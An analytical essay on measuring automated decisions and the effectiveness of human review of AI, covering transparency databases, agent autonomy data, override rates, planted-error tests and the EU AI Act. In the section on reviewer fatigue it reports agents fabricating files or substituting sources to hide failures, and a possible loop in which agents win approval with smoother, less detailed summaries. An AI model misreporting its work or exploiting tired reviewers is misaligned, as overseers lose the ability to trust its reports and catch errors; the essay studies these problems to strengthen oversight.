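Most of these decisions have little to do with speech. Maynard found in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping submits the large majority of statements, almost all of them about product listings it has taken down. He warns that nearly any total across platforms mainly measures Google Shopping. The 43% therefore gives the removal of a shop's product listing the same weight as the closure of a journalist's account. The database records the type of restriction, from labelling a post to terminating an account, and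 an analyst could use this to weight the decisions. But it has no field for how many people would have seen the post or how much income the account's owner lost.

Separate figures for each platform are more informative. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 with the summary reports those platforms must publish for the same period. The table shows five of the eight.

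| Platform | Statements (millions) | Automation according to the statements | The platform's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| TikTok | 169.3 | 91% fully automated | Similar proportion automated |
| Pinterest | 169.1 | 99% partially automated | Very high levels of full automation |
| Instagram | 53.2 | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
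| X | 0.2 | Almost none automated | 20.9 million further actions that are missing from the database |

TikTok and Pinterest submitted almost the same number of statements. Their combined automated share is about 46% if only fully automated decisions count, and at least 95% if partially automated decisions count too. Nobody outside the companies can say which figure is more accurate, because "partially automated" could mean that a moderator judged each post with the help of software, or that a moderator once approved a rule that software then applied to millions of images. Pinterest's own report shows high levels of full automation, which suggests something closer to the second.

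### How far to trust the moderation figures

The contradictions go beyond Pinterest. X classified nearly all its decisions as manual but usually acted on the same day users posted the content, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. YouTube and LinkedIn also described much more automation in their own reports than in their statements. Such discrepancies have persisted. Two earlier audits, *Automated Transparency* (2024) and *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of full automation in one place and none in the other.

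Statements missing from the database distort the share further. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database contains only 0.17 million. Snapchat reported 19.8 million, and the database contains 0.7 million. If platforms mainly leave out routine automatic removals, the true share is higher than the one calculated from the database.

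Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two sets of figures and understand the categories differently. They propose that the Commission explicitly define full, partial and no automation. The Commission standardised the format of the summary reports from July 2025, but this doesn't help much if companies use "partially" and "fully" to mean different things.

Delays also make the database less useful for early warning. Half of X's statements arrived more than 30 days after the decision, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days in the six-month period. Snapchat and LinkedIn usually reported decisions on the same day.

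Outsiders also cannot use the database to check whether the decisions were right. It does not contain the posts or information about users' options for redress, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission removes the daily files from public download after 18 months and plans to keep only summary statistics for five years. Anyone who wants to study how automation changes over a decade will have to save the data as it appears.

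Despite all this, the database is a considerable achievement. It records billions of decisions individually, and platforms have to fill in a field about automation for each one. Banks, insurers and welfare agencies publish nothing comparable.

### Registers of government algorithms

Governments usually publish descriptions of their algorithms rather than the share of decisions made without human review. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the Dutch government's algorithm register have an entry for each tool, which typically covers its purpose, the organisation responsible for it, the data it uses and the part people play in the process. The British form also has a field for how often the organisation uses the tool.

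Citizens can learn from these entries that a tool exists and whom to ask about it. The entries can't be used to calculate the share of decisions that are automated, because they describe what is supposed to happen and don't record individual decisions. A statement in an entry that a caseworker makes the final decision would be accurate whether the caseworker spent an hour or four seconds on each case. Each tool gets one entry, whether it sorts incoming letters or flags people for benefit fraud investigations. Agencies may also have tools they haven't registered, so a register may grow because of more automation or just more complete registration.

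Registers would be far more useful if each entry included three annual figures: how many decisions the tool contributed to, how many of those a person reviewed, and how many the reviewer changed. Most agencies could probably get the first from their case management software. To report the second, they would have to define what counts as a review.

### A million actions by AI agents

The databases and registers cover systems that repeatedly decide one kind of case. AI agents are harder to count because they carry out long chains of different actions. The most detailed public evidence about them comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents that run on Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running some code or sending a message.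 The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could only look at each action in isolation. The second source covers only one product, Claude Code, but Anthropic could follow whole sessions.

Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, so Claude itself classified each tool call from the instructions and conversation that preceded it. It classified 73% as having a human in the loop in some way, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

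Since 73% of actions appeared to have a human "in the loop in some way," the other 27%, or about 270,000 in the sample, had no apparent human involvement. That 27% may be too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The 27% could also be too high, because a customer's staff might review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. Having a human "in the loop in some way" is also a much weaker condition than meaningful review.

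The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible is less reassuring than it looks, because it amounts to about 8,000 actions and the headline figures do not show how many of them a person reviewed. If irreversible actions are given a weight of 100 and all others a weight of 1, as in the bank example, the published percentages are compatible with an automated share by stakes anywhere from 15%, if people reviewed all the irreversible actions, to 59%, if they reviewed none.

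Claude also scored the actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be working. Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Only a few groups scored high on both. These risk scores are the closest thing to ready-made weights in any of these datasets, but Anthropic intends them only for comparison, and an action that scores 6 is not necessarily six times as risky as one that scores 1. Some of the actions scored as riskiest were probably security tests with nothing real at stake.

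Human involvement fell with task complexity, from 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% in the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that people with complex tasks may be more experienced and so give the AI more independence. If complex tasks also tend to have higher stakes, counting all actions equally will give a lower automated share than weighting them by their stakes.

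The sample is biased toward agents that take many actions, because Anthropic drew it from individual actions. An agent that edits a file 500 times counts 500 times, while one that makes a single large payment counts once. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The study also covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

### Do experienced users stop supervising?

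The Claude Code figures that CFA UK reproduced come from this study. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. Measured by approvals, human review was much lower among the more experienced users.

Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving every step.

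This reading is reasonable, but the pattern could have other causes. A new user who dislikes an action the agent proposes can refuse permission, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn on automatic approval, interrupting becomes the only way to object, so interruptions could rise even if they object less often overall. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to show that the total of refusals and interruptions did not fall.

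Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or correct something (32%). In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

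The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study appeared five months later must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate the effect of experience from that of enthusiasm.

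Some of the other figures fit either reading. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Perhaps the staff intervened less because less went wrong. The 99.9th-percentile turn, a measure of the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before declining somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the change was confined to a small number of ambitious tasks.

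Users who are still asked to approve agents' actions one by one grant 93% of the requests, according to *The human in the loop illusion* in the trade newsletter Resilient Cyber. That rate alone doesn't show how carefully they read the requests.

Programmers can also supervise an agent by watching it, rather than approving each step, more easily than most people can, because they can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. If a bank copied experienced programmers and stopped approving each step, it would still have no quick way to test whether a loan was sound.

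Anthropic advises lawmakers against requiring a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, and recommends focusing on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells such agents and would lose from a rule that slowed them down, but Baum and Laux, who don't sell them, also do not rank approval above monitoring. If lawmakers take this advice, the share of decisions made without human review will become harder to interpret, because a session in which nobody intervened might have had an attentive supervisor who saw no reason to, or a user who wasn't watching.

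## Whether human review changes the outcome

Human review can change an outcome only if the reviewer might change the decision, and the share of decisions that are automated doesn't measure this. Five kinds of evidence can help: how often reviewers overrule the machine, how long they spend on each case, how many planted errors they catch, what they thought before they saw the machine's answer, and how outcomes would differ without the review.

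*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists seven conditions for effective human review of AI systems that write, defend and test software, with an indicator for each. Five of the conditions concern the review itself and apply equally well to reviewing AI decisions about loans or diagnoses.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The reviewer could do the task unaided | Planted errors caught without the machine's help |
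| The reviewer has enough time | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue |
| The reviewer has the relevant information | Fields missing from decision records |
| The reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the machine's | Proportion of decisions with a judgement recorded first; rate of disagreement |
| The reviewer stays vigilant | Planted errors caught over time; override rate against the machine's measured error rate |

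The other two conditions are that reviewers are independent of the team that runs the system and have a tested way to halt it. Ghanem reports no new experiments, so the list is a proposal for what to measure.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the proportion of machine recommendations that human reviewers change or reject. It is cheap to calculate wherever an institution stores both the recommendation and the final decision, and it was the first warning sign that Boudreaux named in his RAND interview. But it adds together two very different things, catching the machine's errors and overruling it when it was right. If e is the machine's error rate, c is the proportion of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the proportion of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides, then

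override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewer A catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct recommendations. Reviewer B catches no errors and wrongly overrides 3.1% of the correct ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (out of 500) | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct outputs overridden (out of 9,500) | 95 | 295 | 0 |
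| Override rate | 2.95% | 2.95% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 395 | 795 | 500 |

A and B override at the same rate, but A removes about a fifth of the errors, while B makes the results much worse than they would have been without human review.

If the institution also knows how often the machine is wrong, the override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. A reviewer who overrides 2.95% of outputs when 5% are wrong cannot have caught more than 59% of the errors. The credit officer changes three results in 50,000 files. If her bank's model is wrong on 1% of files, it makes 500 bad recommendations a year, and she catches at most three of them.

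Ghanem says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is right over thousands of cases but too strict over a few. A machine that errs 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right, which would leave a careful reviewer with nothing to correct.

Measuring the machine's error rate takes the most work, because someone has to establish the right answers for a sample of cases without relying on the machine or the reviewer. This is sometimes impossible. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

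Changes in the override rate over time are also ambiguous. If the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and reviewer A works exactly as before, her override rate drops to 1.39%. An observer might wrongly conclude that she had stopped paying attention. Her reviews would also now do more harm than good, because the machine would make fewer errors for her to catch while she wrongly overruled it about as often as before. In 10,000 cases, she would catch 40 errors and introduce 99.

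*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* gives an example of doctors overriding AI too much. Five cardiologists checked heart ultrasounds for a narrowed valve, with and without AI advice. None of them consistently accepted the advice, and in general, those who accepted it more often improved their accuracy more. The overall gain was small and not statistically significant. Still, a regulator who took a high override rate as proof of good oversight would have tended to rank highest the cardiologists whose accuracy improved least.

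### Seconds per case

A very short review time can show that decisions were not properly reviewed, even when nobody knows whether they were right. In the best-known case, the news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis on the insurer's list, and the doctors signed the denials in batches.

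Cigna objected that the software only matched billing codes and was not AI, and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Patients could still be left with the bill. Customers sued in a federal court in California in July 2023, and in 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to proceed. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed professional, not AI alone, to decide whether an insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. But Cigna's denials already had doctors' signatures, so an inspector looking for a similar practice today would also need data on how long the reviews took.

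Short review times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who keeps a file open for twenty minutes may not be reading it the whole time. An average can also hide a mix of a few careful reviews and many instant ones, so an institution should look at the whole distribution.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for two patterns. In the first, review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, although reviewers also get faster as they learn the job. In the second, review time does not increase when cases get more complicated. If a credit officer spends two minutes on a small car loan and two minutes on a loan to a company with six subsidiaries, she probably isn't reading the second file properly. The bank can check for the second pattern without any earlier data.

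### Planted errors

A planted-error test directly measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. The institution inserts known errors into the reviewers' normal work, counts how many they catch, and removes the rest before they take effect.

The tests matter because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for or heeding contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that works like a planted-error test. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

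| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The 30% error rate was also chosen for the experiment and is not based on any product.

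An institution that copies this design has to plant enough errors to estimate catch rates reliably. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 20, her estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Planting 20 errors for each of 50 reviewers would give a good estimate of the institution's overall catch rate, but not of any one reviewer's.

The planted errors also need to resemble the machine's own. Ghanem borrows a result from research on software reliability to show why:

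proportion of cases where an error slips through = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the model tends to fail on the same cases as the reviewer. For example, suppose half of a bank's files are easy and half are hard. The model errs on 1% of the easy files and 9% of the hard ones, and the officer misses 20% of the errors in easy files and 80% in hard ones. Uncaught errors then remain in 3.7% of files. Multiplying the model's average error rate (5%) by the officer's average miss rate (50%) gives only 2.5%, because it ignores the fact that most of the model's errors are in the hard files, where the officer misses more of them.

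If the bank planted errors evenly across easy and hard files, the reviewer would catch 50% of them but only 26% of the model's real errors. Ghanem proposes reporting the miss rate on real errors divided by the miss rate on planted ones, which is about 1.5 here (74% divided by 50%). A ratio of 1 would mean that the planted errors are a fair test. To calculate the ratio, the bank would need another way to find a sample of the model's real errors, such as having a second team recheck old files.

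Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss planted errors. They acknowledge that these tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff. Reviewers evaluated this way would have a reason to flag anything that looked odd. That would raise their catch rate but also their wrongful overrides, so an institution should report both.

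### Judging before seeing the answer

An institution could also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. This would help show whether a credit officer, for example, agrees with the model or merely defers to it. If her first judgement matches the model's on 85% of files and her final decision matches it on 99.99%, she is giving up her own view on about 15% of files. That may be sensible if the model is better than she is, but the bank would at least know she was doing it.

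Many designers also hope that people will be less likely to defer to AI if they make their own judgment first. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance on AI. A trial published in November 2026 tested the idea on a machine that was breaking down.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before classifying each sound. The other half classified each sound first,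 then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% they would have been expected to catch by tossing a coin.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% right after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 65% for those who saw it from the start. The gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. The first judgements did not get significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated, which shows that participants could still classify the sounds but then switched from correct answers to wrong ones.

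Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Participants' confidence in their own first judgements began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

The trial was small, and real doctors can examine the patient and order other tests. The AI's decline was also unusually fast and severe. A hospital's AI would more likely deteriorate slowly or only for some patients, which would probably be harder to notice. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so some of the drop in accuracy might come from confusion.

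### Taking away the reviewer, or the machine

The most direct measure of a reviewer's effect is how often outcomes would differ without her. If the machine's recommendation would take effect in her absence, this is the override rate, with all its problems. To learn more, the institution has to find out whether her overrides led to better outcomes than the machine's recommendations would have.

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if people working with an AI do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than people alone. Their participants met neither standard consistently. In the first block, participants working with the AI scored 81%, below the AI's own 90%. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than their own first judgements.

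The last block shows why the second standard matters. Patients there would have been better off if the hospital had switched the AI off, even though review changed more than half of the outcomes, all for the better. An observer who only compared results with and without the reviewers would have called the review a success.

An institution could run both comparisons on its own work. It would store the machine's recommendation and the reviewer's decision for each case, have staff decide a few randomly chosen cases without the machine, and ask independent experts to judge a sample without knowing who or what had decided each case. This would take a lot of the experts' time, which the machine was meant to save. The comparisons would also miss some indirect effects of having reviewers. For example, developers may build a model more carefully if they know people will check its work.

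### How routine approval raises an agent's autonomy

Reviewers who approve everything also change the kind of system an institution has. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose first author used to head the US regulator of national banks, sorts AI agents into five tiers of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task within set limits and asks for help when it is uncertain.

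Hsu and colleagues give the example of a T2 agent that collects a loan applicant's credit history, verifies their income and fills in the application, but pauses for approval before each change to the bank's records. They would classify it as T2 only if the logs show that staff take time over approvals, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. If staff consistently approve by reflex, the agent is at T3, whatever its settings are. Hsu and colleagues suggest confirming this by periodically inserting incorrect actions and intercepting them before they take effect.

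A bank's agent can therefore become more autonomous without any change to the software or any decision by the bank. This is a problem if the bank never built other safeguards because it relied on human approval. Hsu and colleagues note that a T4 agent, which acts without real-time approval, may be safer than a T3 agent with an unreliable human fallback if the T4 agent has a tested way to stop safely.

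Hsu and colleagues give no cut-off for reflexive approval, however, so two assessors could read the same log and disagree about whether it belongs in T2 or T3. The 93% approval rate that Resilient Cyber reported for agents' requests would fit either tier, because careful reviewers would find little to edit or reject in an excellent agent's requests. The best way to tell whether the agent is excellent or the reviewers are inattentive is to plant errors and see whether the reviewers catch them.

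### Do agents wear out their reviewers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that reviewers' inattention results largely from how companies design agents. They cite the repeated requests for approval, the large number of intermediate steps, and a conflict in the reviewer's job. The person supervising an agent usually also wants the task finished, and each objection delays it.

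Reviewers look for shortcuts. Experienced programmers may trust an agent's plan to describe what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Such shortcuts usually save time and do little harm, but agents sometimes describe their own work inaccurately. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, agents concealed failures by fabricating files or by substituting other sources for ones they could not obtain.

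The most original part of their argument is a feedback loop between tired reviewers and the agents they supervise:

1. A tired reviewer approves plans that sound fluent and confident.
2. The developer counts these approvals as successes and uses them to train the next version.
3. The next version produces smoother summaries that are easier to skim and leave out more detail.
4. Reviewers scrutinise them even less, so their approvals become a worse guide to quality.

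This can happen without anyone intending it, if developers train agents to win approval and approval no longer reflects whether the work is correct. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as potential, and nobody has demonstrated the whole cycle in a real product. They propose testing for part of it by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

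Statements from two companies that sell agents support the first part of the argument. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue, the habit of granting repeated requests without scrutiny, is a core vulnerability. The companies might benefit from having to ask for approval less often, but they were also admitting that one of their own safeguards is weak. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this weakness by exhausting reviewers or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

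*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure, "oversight saturation", which can exist long before any particular error gets through. Counting accidents would therefore detect it late, but a fall in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch could give earlier warning.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people can evaluate a search engine's results at leisure, whereas they have to authorise a sequence of an agent's actions while it is running. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for decline is users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, and neither follows reviewers of agents over several years.

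Another objection is that better-aligned agents will need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers align agents partly by training them on human feedback, and worn-out reviewers give poor feedback. This answer is weaker for agents whose work a computer can check, such as those that write mathematical proofs, because developers can use the results of those checks to train them instead.

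### Can institutions restore review?

A more practical reply is that current review is poor but can be fixed with better interfaces, fewer approvals and clearer accountability. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. Their remedies include letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, having software check whatever doesn't need human judgement, and rotating staff. But they doubt that better tools will be enough, because explanations can be wrong and only help people who are still alert enough to question them.

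The evidence that better interfaces help is mixed. For example, studies conflict on whether it helps to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so a company that builds one may lose customers.

Planting errors in a machine's output might keep reviewers alert as well as measure their attention. Ghanem cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey in which even experts lost vigilance when automation was consistently right and recovered it when reliability varied. But the heart-sound AI's reliability also varied dramatically, and most participants didn't notice.

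There is a strong argument for asking people to approve fewer actions. Microsoft told the same US consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and finds that referring every action to a person can be less safe than referring only some, because each request makes the next review slightly worse. This finding comes from a model of fatigue, not from experiments on people.

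The benefit of human review depends on how the institution chooses what to review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 50 of them wrong, and its reviewer has five hours.

| What she reviews | Time per action | Her catch rate | Errors she sees | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 18 seconds | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| A random 100 | 3 minutes | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| The 100 riskiest, if they contain half the errors | 3 minutes | 80% | 25 | 20 |

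Random sampling catches no more individual errors than a rushed review of every action, but it gives a good estimate of how often the agent goes wrong and may uncover a recurring fault that engineers can then fix everywhere. Reviewing the riskiest actions catches far more errors, but it requires a way to identify those actions, and the agent's own estimate of its uncertainty may be wrong in exactly the cases that matter. Ghanem predicts that auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving each action when volumes are high, but describes this as an untested hypothesis. Audits after the fact only work for actions that people can reverse.

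Of the remedies, accountability has the least numerical evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the output, and that employers not set them productivity targets that penalize scrutiny. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among the people around a system than on one person's interaction with it. Schlicker and colleagues would extend responsibility to hospitals and developers, who can monitor an AI's results across many patients. This seems right when an AI's accuracy falls. A doctor who reviews ten heart sounds can easily miss a drop from 90% to 60%, while a hospital that checks several hundred should detect it quickly.

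### Article 14 and the UK Joint Committee

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring, but does not require anyone to measure that oversight. Under *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

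These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). This regulation is separate from the pending changes to the GDPR.

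Article 14 mostly describes what overseers must be able to do. A bank could comply by training the credit officer and giving her a working override button, even if she never uses it. The duty to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias may achieve particularly little, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that the bias resists training and instruction. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on AI providers, because a system's design and the context of its use also cause the bias. For example, the bank sets the officer's workload at two hundred files a day, and the model's supplier can't change that by warning her about bias.

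The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has come closer to a testable definition of meaningful human involvement. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, concludes that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Recording reviewers' judgements before they see the output would show whether they have such a view, and comparing those judgements with their final decisions would show whether they keep it.

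Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, says reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available. Crick is a chief scientific adviser in the British government but wrote in a personal capacity.

The committee's report has no legal force. Rijo (2026) counts 20 formal recommendations in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, including a dedicated AI Bill, an independent regulator and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Ministers could act on the point about reviewers without a new Bill, because the Data (Use and Access) Act lets them define meaningful human involvement. They could, for instance, require evidence from planted-error tests. The government had two months to respond, and the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry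 of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

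## Whether people can keep up with what AI produces

A reviewer with all the independence and authority that the Joint Committee wants may still fail if work arrives faster than she can examine it. AI companies have published more data on this problem than any other institutions. They use their own agents heavily, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. A bank or ministry has fewer engineers and less reason to hurry, so the same may not happen there.

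### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of oversight in AI research and development (R&D), where oversight means understanding the R&D process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs, oversight capacity is how much people could provide with their expertise, time and tools, and oversight achieved is how much they actually provide.

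oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula leaves out capacity because a company can have capacity it doesn't use. Suppose a bank's loan files need 400 hours of careful review a week. The bank's officers could supply 300 hours but spend only 200, because their managers want them to sell loans. The gap is 200 hours, and new managers could close half of it without hiring anyone. If the number of files doubles and the officers still spend 200 hours on review, the gap grows to 600 hours.

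Hours are a crude unit, since an hour from someone who understands lending is worth more than an hour from someone who doesn't, but Chan and colleagues do not propose a better one. They track changes in demand rather than its level because people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for oversight.

AI can make it harder or easier for people to keep up with the work it produces. Agents produce more work to check, and they may make more or fewer errors than people. They can also free researchers from routine tasks and leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. But a company may respond by employing fewer researchers, and those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to spot mistakes.

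### Six metrics that bear on control

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, of which six bear most directly on control.

The first is a survey about *high-stakes decisions*, such as launching a large training run or releasing a model. Each time the company makes one, staff record whether AI generated the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. They also record what human oversight there was. The question about options could detect agenda control, which a count of coalitions misses. However, staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations.

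To measure *researchers' time*, software would classify the activity on researchers' screens, such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI output. More hours of review mean more oversight, but people still fall further behind if AI output rises faster. The software also can't distinguish hard thinking from skimming.

*Defects by level of review* comes closest to measuring the gap itself. For a random sample of AI outputs, the company records what kind of review each had, what defects it contained, how serious they were and when someone found them. If a growing share of serious defects surfaces only after release, oversight is falling behind. Comparing levels of review is harder because companies usually examine risky changes most closely, so heavily reviewed code could have more defects than code that nobody read. To measure the effect of review, a company would have to give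 extra review to some changes chosen at random.

*Permission lists* set out which actions AI systems may take and who must approve them. They describe formal authority, which may differ from practice. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that exceptions may be easy to get and approvals perfunctory. Comparing lists from different dates would still show when a company stopped requiring a person to approve certain actions, such as changes to the software it runs.

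*Headcount* covers the number and seniority of researchers in each team. A fall could reduce oversight capacity, but the cause might be a shortage of money rather than automation. Headcount can also rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable in the tasks that AI can't yet do.

The *capital share* is the percentage of R&D spending that goes to computing. It should rise as machines replace researchers, but it also rises when chips become more expensive or a company trains a bigger model.

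| Metric | Feasibility | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Headcount | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Capital share | High | Moderate |

These ratings come from Chan and colleagues. Capital share is the easiest metric to collect but the least informative about control, and the two most informative metrics are the hardest to collect. If companies publish whichever metrics are easiest to collect, the public will learn how much they automate but very little about how well they oversee that automation.

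Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics are lagging indicators. A company could automate nearly all its research and still depend on people to set the direction. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics but could greatly speed up AI progress. Companies may define tasks and defects differently, and outsiders would struggle to verify the figures companies collect about themselves.

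### Six agent hours for every human hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. The ratio leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. At that ratio, an employee who works 40 hours a week would direct about 240 hours of agents' work on average. If she spent eight of her hours supervising it, she would have to cover 30 hours of agents' work in each.

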